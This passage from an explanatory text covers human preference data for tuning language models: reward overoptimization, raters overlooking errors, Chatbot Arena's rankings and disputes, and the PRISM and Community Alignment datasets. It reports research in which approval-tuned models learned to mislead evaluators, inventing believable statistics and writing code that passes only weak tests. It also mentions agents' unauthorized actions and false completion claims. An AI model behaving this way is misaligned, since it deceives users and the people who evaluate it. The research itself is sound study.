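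Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 16 answers gives a gold score of 0.90. The best of 150 gives the peak score of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66, although the proxy gives it the highest score of the three. For reinforcement learning, d · (α − β · log d) fits better and has the same general shape. The researchers derived the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

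Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so a team can't use these results to work out how many comparisons to buy.

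The drift penalty worked like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was no higher with it than without it. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result. They also calculate that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during training should raise the final gold score, which supports buying data in batches, but they didn't test this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Nearly the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and correcting for length didn't eliminate the decline.

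In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, but real raters make mistakes. A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

### Confident answers and overlooked errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which mistakes raters miss. One group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, while another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors did.

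The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Excluding refusals, they found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, so they reported errors about three times as often in the style that was more accurate.

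The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent about three minutes or less on each pair. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks are not a neutral standard, and the cautious answers were often shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by small differences in strictness.

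Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta had tuned with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally high. This only hints at the effect of training, because the models differed in many other ways.

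### Approval without correctness

If raters overlook certain errors, training on their approval could make those errors more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

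The researchers tuned the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This resembled how the students checked code.

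| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before tuning | Wrong answers approved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Tuning barely improved the correctness of the models' answers in any of the three cases. In the first, readers' judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after tuning, which is worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after tuning, so they had not become lazier. The tuned model invented more believable statistics and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The tuned programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test that a student wrote.

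Nobody intended these models to be misleading. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers fooled people far less often, so the cause was probably the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used small models and strict time limits, and people given an hour might have caught more errors. But a win rate based on hurried judgements would have shown an improvement in all three cases.

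### What has followed paid comparisons

Professional raters still produce preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert, whose book describes practice as of 2026. Because of the cost, new teams often use AI feedback instead, in which a language model picks the better answer, or a reward model someone else trained. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this works compared with human data. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and how they collected it.

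A language model can judge new answers within minutes, so its comparisons don't have to become outdated while a team waits for a delivery. But comparisons from a model don't prevent overoptimization. The gold judge in Gao and colleagues' experiments was a model, and policies still learned to exploit the proxy reward models trained on its choices.

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of questions. For the shoe shop's chatbot, the list might include whether the reply gives the correct refund period, mentions the free repair and avoids promises that the shop won't keep. A person or an LLM judge answers each question, and the points add up to a reward. OpenAI's raters already filled in a checklist when they evaluated InstructGPT, with items such as whether an answer broke an explicit constraint. But one flaw can still affect a rater's answers to several questions. When Hosking and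 colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, raters marked them down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suggest using trained raters who have a reason to be careful.

Human work has also shifted towards harder material. Lambert writes that, apart from comparisons, companies now mainly pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Specialists in mathematics and programming are so scarce that companies have to book them weeks ahead. Even experts may make mistakes if they rush their checks, since the students who misjudged programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew the programming language well.

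Checkable rewards avoid the rater where a program can test the answer, but they are only as good as the test. Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as a checkable reward, and one program by the tuned model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Rewarding only programs that passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, did improve correctness.

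Some companies have their users make the comparisons. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each request and tunes its models on the ones people select. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert was shown two answers so alike that OpenAI would have learned very little from his choice.

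## Chatbot Arena: user votes as a test of models

Chatbot Arena also asks people to choose between two answers, but its operators use the votes mainly to rank models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the website in April 2023 as an academic project. It now belongs to a company and has been called Arena since January 2026.

Before then, developers mostly compared language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. These are cheap and easy to repeat, but *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists three weaknesses. Questions with one right answer don't resemble much of what people ask a chatbot. The questions also stay the same for years, so they and their answers can leak into a model's training data. And for many tasks, nobody can write an answer key. A benchmark could test whether the shoe shop's chatbot gives the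 correct refund period, but not whether customers find its explanation clear. Chatbot Arena took its questions from visitors and used their votes instead of an answer key.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the platform, shown side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation and then presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking. The operators also discard conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker.

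Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because thousands of strangers would use a 1-to-10 scale differently. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, using one score per model instead of one per answer. Two models don't have to meet. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula places A above C. The leaderboard uses the same scale as chess ratings:

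P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. Leaving ties aside, A should win 64 of 100 comparisons. A lead of 17 points gives 52%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In the founding paper's design, the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, because it takes more votes to tell close rivals apart. To stop this from distorting the ratings, the operators divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, much as Joachims and colleagues did with clicks. In a simulation, estimating win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this method and 6,800 with random pairs. The ratings remain uncertain, and since November 2025 Arena has listed the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have.

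### Visitors and experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles (the site's term for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Experts, all Berkeley graduate students, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Visitors agreed with each expert | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, each expert |
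|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

The researchers conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a right answer, and most of the remaining gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also overlooked errors.

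The agreement figures are inflated because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. Ignoring ties, two judges who picked it at random in 81.2% and 89.4% of battles would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). Visitors and the first expert agreed no more often than that on the Llama battles. In the other three combinations of visitors and experts, agreement was 5 to 12 points above baselines calculated the same way. Votes between two closely matched models, which decide the top of the leaderboard, are probably harder to judge correctly.

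Visitors also saw a smaller difference between the models than the experts did. Their votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 250 rating points ahead of Llama-2-13B, while the experts' verdicts put it 330 to 370 points ahead.

A rating also depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues had a language model compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B to 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. A single rating averages over these differences, and the mix of topics depends on the visitors, whom Chiang and colleagues expected to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. The team also notes that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

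### Correcting for style

Some models gained votes through longer answers and heavier formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research organization that then ran the site, introduced style control, which adds four features to the regression that produces the ratings: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. In outline, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ · (style of A − style of B))

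Here r is a model's score, σ is the logistic function, and γ contains one weight for each style feature. The operators estimate the scores and the weights together from all the votes. If visitors tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the weight for length rises to account for those wins, and models that write long answers lose points. Suppose one model leads another by 100 points and its answers are usually longer. If the difference in length is worth 60 points, the model's lead shrinks to 40 points and its expected win rate falls from 64% to 56%.

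Arena reports that the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and substantially raised the rankings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Style control relies on patterns in past votes, since nobody varied the length of answers at random. It therefore can't show whether visitors preferred length itself or the extra information that longer answers often contain. If they wanted the information, the correction penalizes models for being thorough. It also covers only the listed features. Arena later developed a similar correction for sentiment, after noticing that newer models wrote in a more emotional style.

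### Llama 4: a model tuned for voters

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick appeared to rank second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Visitors had judged a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that Meta had openly labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the released model. When they tried the public version, it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site.

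The operators responded with a statement that Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced on 8 April. They wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the site and announced tighter rules.

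Nothing in this account suggests that the votes were false, and visitors may well have preferred the experimental model. But its rank was not a reliable guide to the model they could download. Tuning for votes may also do little for accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes made answers more convincing but not much more accurate. The leaderboard could not show whether Meta's customization had the same effect.

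### Publishing the best of many versions

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard favoured a few large companies. They examined records of about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models, and they disclose this.

The researchers found that companies could test several anonymous versions of a model and see every result, while the public saw only the released version's score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

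This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200, and luck makes each measured rating 11 points too high or too low, with equal probability. The better result is 1,211 unless both ratings are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The better result therefore averages 0.75 × 1,211 + 0.25 × 1,189 = 1,205.5, and the company can publish just that result.

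Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve, so more copies continue to help:

expected best rating = true rating + c(n) · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the error, and c(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. An s of 11 points corresponds to a 95% margin of about 21 points, similar to the margin the site reported for one of Cohere's models.

| Identical copies tested | c(n) | Expected best rating |
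|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,222 |

A false lead of 22 points raises the expected win rate only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model past several others on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

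Arena's operators disputed the significance of this test, replying that the two margins of error overlap, so the result is consistent with equal quality. That is correct, since two identical copies with errors of this size would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the error.

Arena's stronger reply was that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote. If a company selects the luckiest of 27 copies and the site then collects nine times as many new votes on it, the inflation falls from 22 points to about 2. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected to a claim that private testing could add 100 points, which came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the result of this simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points for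 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text.

Fresh votes don't remove real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues tested two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, one scored 1,059 and the other 1,097. Arena considers it useful that companies can find their best version this way. That is a fair defence if the version that wins votes also serves users best. But if the versions differ mainly in how they please visitors, choosing among many of them optimizes a proxy, much like picking the best of n answers with an imperfect reward model. Willison complained that the operators' first response avoided the issue of selective publication. The unpublished scores would also have shown how well a company's other attempts had done.

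The two sides also disagree about the rules. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that only some companies knew about. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including some that handle images.

### Prompts as training data

Each battle also sends a visitor's prompt to the companies whose models answer it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of these data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Companies with more private versions collected more prompts, as did those whose models the site showed more often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the start-up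 Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Arena also disputed the researchers' figure for the share of open models, which was 8.8% against its own 40.9%. Much of this difference is a matter of definition, because the 8.8% counts only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%.

These data could help a company prepare for the test, because some prompts recur. In January, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the opponent.

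| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a benchmark with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The MMLU scores fell slightly, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, since training on conversations would not necessarily improve answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The experiment doesn't show how much the models would have improved on other open-ended requests. Arena objected that no human voted in this test, so it can't establish a gain on the real leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation might weaken for models trained specifically on Arena data.

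Preparing for Arena's prompts differs from preparing for ordinary use. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. Singh and colleagues also cite a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

The mix of prompts changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Models that no longer take part keep ratings based on the older prompts. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, the final order of all four models changed when they removed one just before the mix of tasks shifted.

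### Dishonest votes

Anyone can vote, so a person with a stake in a model's rank could try to influence it. The main defence is that the models are anonymous, since voters who can't identify a model can't consistently favour it. This defence weakens when a model has a recognizable style. A new model's rank is also easier to shift because it has few votes.

Chiang and colleagues developed a statistical check that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. A long run of unusual votes is unlikely to be chance. The check runs at random moments so that a manipulator can't plan around it. They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as someone who had typed "hi" a hundred times. At one setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 correctly, but missed the other 12 suspicious users. Many of the users it missed behaved oddly only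 some of the time, and a careful manipulator would presumably do the same.

### The platform in late 2026

The university project became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in spring 2025 and traded as LMArena until it shortened the name. Its leaders came from the Berkeley team, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company raised $100 million in its first investment round in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, and another $150 million in January 2026. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that it raised $200 million in October in a round led by the investment firms Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

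The number of votes grew from 240,000 in January 2024 to more than 82 million by June 2026, when Arena also reported over 10 million monthly users and annualized revenue of $100 million. The revenue comes from evaluations sold to AI laboratories and other businesses. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This conflict of interest makes public rules and data more important, though it doesn't prove that any ranking is wrong.

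The rules now address the Llama 4 problem. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. The company must also announce a release within two weeks and keep the model accessible for at least 30 days. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and specifies that the release must be global.

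Arena still sets no fixed limit on how many private versions a company may test, and it still shares the results only with that company. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Arena instead marks a score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release, and removes the label once it has enough new votes. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best. Arena also gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve them, so visitors' prompts are used for development as well as testing.

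Some of Arena's newer rankings don't have to wait for a new vote on every comparison. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that in July 2026 it introduced AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models built from millions of visitors' preferences. A company that tunes against such a ranking could exploit the reward model's errors, as policies did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index for agents, systems that carry out tasks somewhat independently. It measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed a task, which a visitor comparing two finished answers could easily miss.

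## PRISM and Community Alignment: users who disagree

Chatbot Arena's ratings and reward models combine people's preferences without accounting for who holds them. If tastes differ, the combined score may suit only some people, and a developer can't tell unless the data identify which judgements came from the same person. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include that information.

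### PRISM: ratings linked to people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The samples from the United States and Britain roughly matched each country's census for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. All participants spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

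PRISM participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held about six conversations each: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with the best one. Answers had to be under 50 words so that length wouldn't decide the ratings. No guidelines defined a good answer, so participants judged more like users than annotators, although they were paid £9 an hour. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile under a pseudonym.

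Model rankings depended on who gave the ratings. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. Llama-7B dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because the order of the top ten models also changed considerably across random samples of 100 participants. Topics mattered too, but people disagreed even when they asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and groups like these still preferred different answers.

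Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the chosen model tended to be worse for the American sample as a whole than when 100 representative people chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the average for the whole sample was better, but non-white participants were worse off. No choice could please everyone, since American participants preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when it was among the opening answers they saw.

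### Community Alignment: answers that differ

People can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, their choices can't reveal this difference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, found that candidate replies are often too similar to reveal such differences.

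The Community Alignment study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between model-generated answers that the researchers had curated by hand to reflect traditional or secular values and a focus on security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

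Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Because the runs are independent, each tends towards the model's usual values. On average across the models, only 15% of four-answer sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a security-minded one. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably make the values more varied.

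Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. Coverage of traditional and security-minded answers rose to 60% and 53%. They then tuned models to favour particular values, using GPT-4o to choose between the candidates. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 models, the tuned models expressed the desired value little better than the originals. With the new method, the tuned models won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the test shows that models could learn the differences, but not that users would be happier.

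Community Alignment, the dataset the team collected with this method, has fewer countries than PRISM but more data per person.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | 0 | 2,582 |

The last row matters because several people judged the same answers, so their disagreements don't come from differences in topic. Participants also explained 44% of their choices. However, they were paid annotators, and the researchers supplied some of the prompts.

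### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose 60% of the shoe shop's customers mildly prefer brief answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. Their satisfaction, out of 10, is as follows:

| | Brief answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% | 6 | 5 |
| The 40% | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 4.4 | 6.6 |

If everyone always picks the answer they like better, brief answers win 60% of the pooled comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this result by giving brief answers a reward ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points, higher than long ones. If a policy starts out equally likely to write either kind and is tuned on this reward with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy makes brief answers e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 times, as likely as long ones. It writes briefly 98% of the time, and average satisfaction is close to 4.4. Giving each group its preferred length would raise the average to 7.2.

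The reward model doesn't capture how much each group cares or who belongs to it. The brief answer would have the same 0.41 lead if all customers were nearly indifferent and each picked it 60% of the time.

Inconsistent choices can preserve some information about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose customers with a mild preference pick the brief answer 62% of the time, while those with a strong preference pick the long one 97% of the time. Brief answers win about 38% of the comparisons, so the policy learns to write long ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that people choose in this noisy way and examine how bad the outcome can still be. They divide the best achievable average satisfaction by the average that a method achieves. In the example with consistent choices, this ratio is 6.6 / 4.4 = 1.5.

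In the worst case, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially as people choose more consistently. It grows only in proportion to that consistency for Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable if each user supplies just one comparison. These are worst cases, not measurements of real products. Nash learning doesn't resolve every conflict. With the consistent customers above, it would also give everyone brief answers, since 60% prefer them.

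### Pooled comparisons as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

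With two answers, the majority's choice wins, but adding a third can change the outcome. Suppose the shop also tests a padded answer, which is long and repetitive. The 60% rank the brief answer first, then the long one, then the padded one. The 40% rank the long answer first, then the padded one, then the brief one.

| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against long | Wins against padded | Borda count |
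|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief answer beats each of the others, but the long one now gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count. The developer changed the result by adding an answer that nobody likes best, even though nobody's opinion of the brief and long answers changed. The choice of candidates therefore affects which answer wins as well as which preferences are visible.

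Voters also have a reason to lie. If the 60% claim to prefer padded answers to long ones, the long answer's count falls to 40% and the brief answer wins. Elections are an imperfect comparison, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a model can write countless answers and changes as developers collect data.

Pooling works well when disagreement is random noise that affects all answers alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model then ranks answers by average satisfaction. Pooling can fail when a minority has much more at stake. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so training removes it from the answers. The majority then has slightly less to read, but a poorer student may miss out on money for university.

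No method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, because it could let a small group with extreme views decide what everybody gets.

### Weights and distributions

A developer who knows which group made each comparison can give some groups more weight. This helps when raters don't resemble users, for instance if people who like long answers make up 40% of customers but only 10% of raters. Weighting doesn't resolve real disagreement among users, though. In the two-answer example, giving the minority's choices more than 1.5 times the weight of the majority's switches everyone from brief to long answers. That raises average satisfaction, but the developer can't learn from the comparisons that such a weight should be used. Manning's *The Nature of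 Preferences*, a publisher's summary of a chapter on RLHF, notes that no way of combining preferences can meet every standard of fairness.

Another remedy is to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's preference data, which hid the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by pooling judgments from raters who had assessed one or the other. A standard reward model trained on this data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The figure was 13% for a model that predicted a range and judged each answer by the bottom of it. This model was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the standard model.

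Predicting a range without this caution made the result slightly worse, at 32%. The tests covered only reward models, not a chatbot tuned on them, and the disagreement came from different instructions rather than different tastes. In the shoe shop's case, the developer could tell from a wide range that customers disagree about length, but not which customer wants which answer.

### A reward for each person

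A personal reward model can make that distinction, but training one from scratch takes more data than most people provide. *EXACT* (2026) reports results for separate reward models trained for each participant in PRISM, which has about 20 comparisons per person. The models predicted 50–59% of participants' choices, compared with 50% for guessing, depending on the underlying language model.

People's tastes overlap, so newer methods learn some base rewards from everyone and estimate only the weights for each person:

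reward for user u = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + …

If r₁ happened to measure brevity and r₂ detail, a few choices could place a customer in one group or the other. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimated the weights from 10 responses per user. In its human evaluation, the personalized answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers.

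Some methods need even less data from each user. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicted 59.8% of choices in Chatbot Arena data after seeing one earlier comparison from each user, 64.6% after two and 72.7% after three. A fourth comparison didn't help. On PRISM, its accuracy was between 65% and 68%. Larger models don't necessarily do better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family, and no reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any category.

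Three comparisons may still be more than a typical visitor provides. One release of Chatbot Arena data had 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, or about 2.5 each. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a test from this data, keeping only people with at least five comparisons and only comparisons on which automatic judges disagreed. Results on data selected this way don't show how well a method serves an occasional user.

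Personal tuning can also damage other abilities. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) found that individual reward models became worse at judging safety and reasoning on two datasets where personalization had improved predictions. On a third, where users differed little, personalization had almost no effect on predictions or on these abilities.

### PRISM participants judge the results

In September 2025, PRISM participants returned to test models trained on their own ratings from two years earlier. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of them talk to four versions of Llama without telling them which was which. The comparison separated the benefit of training on a person's own ratings from the benefit of preference tuning in general.

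| Version | Chosen after the first answer | Final rating compared with the standard model, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on everyone's ratings, with a learned code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled tuning alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Either people share more preferences than the debate about disagreement suggests, or the test missed some of their differences. Participants may have raised much the same topics as before, in which case the pooled model already suited them. Both tuned models were rated higher partly because their answers were longer, but the personalized model still beat the standard model after correcting for length.

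The experiment also casts doubt on studies that replace people with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the participants and held the conversations, it reproduced their overall ranking of the four versions. But it picked the same favourite as the person it was imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Letting users decide

A company can ask users what they like instead of inferring it. The shoe shop could offer a switch between brief and full answers, which would raise average satisfaction to 7.2 without a personal reward model. For this to work, the shop would have to know that its customers disagreed about length, and the customers would have to use the switch. People also can't always describe what they like. In PRISM, the qualities participants rated as important in the survey only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers.

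Written descriptions did poorly in *PRISM-X*, but this is limited evidence against this approach. The researchers wrote the descriptions from survey data or had GPT-4o compile them, the models were small, and the versions that used the descriptions gave the shortest answers. Settings that users choose and correct themselves might work better. Users' tastes were stable enough for such settings to last, since 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

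### Objections to personalization

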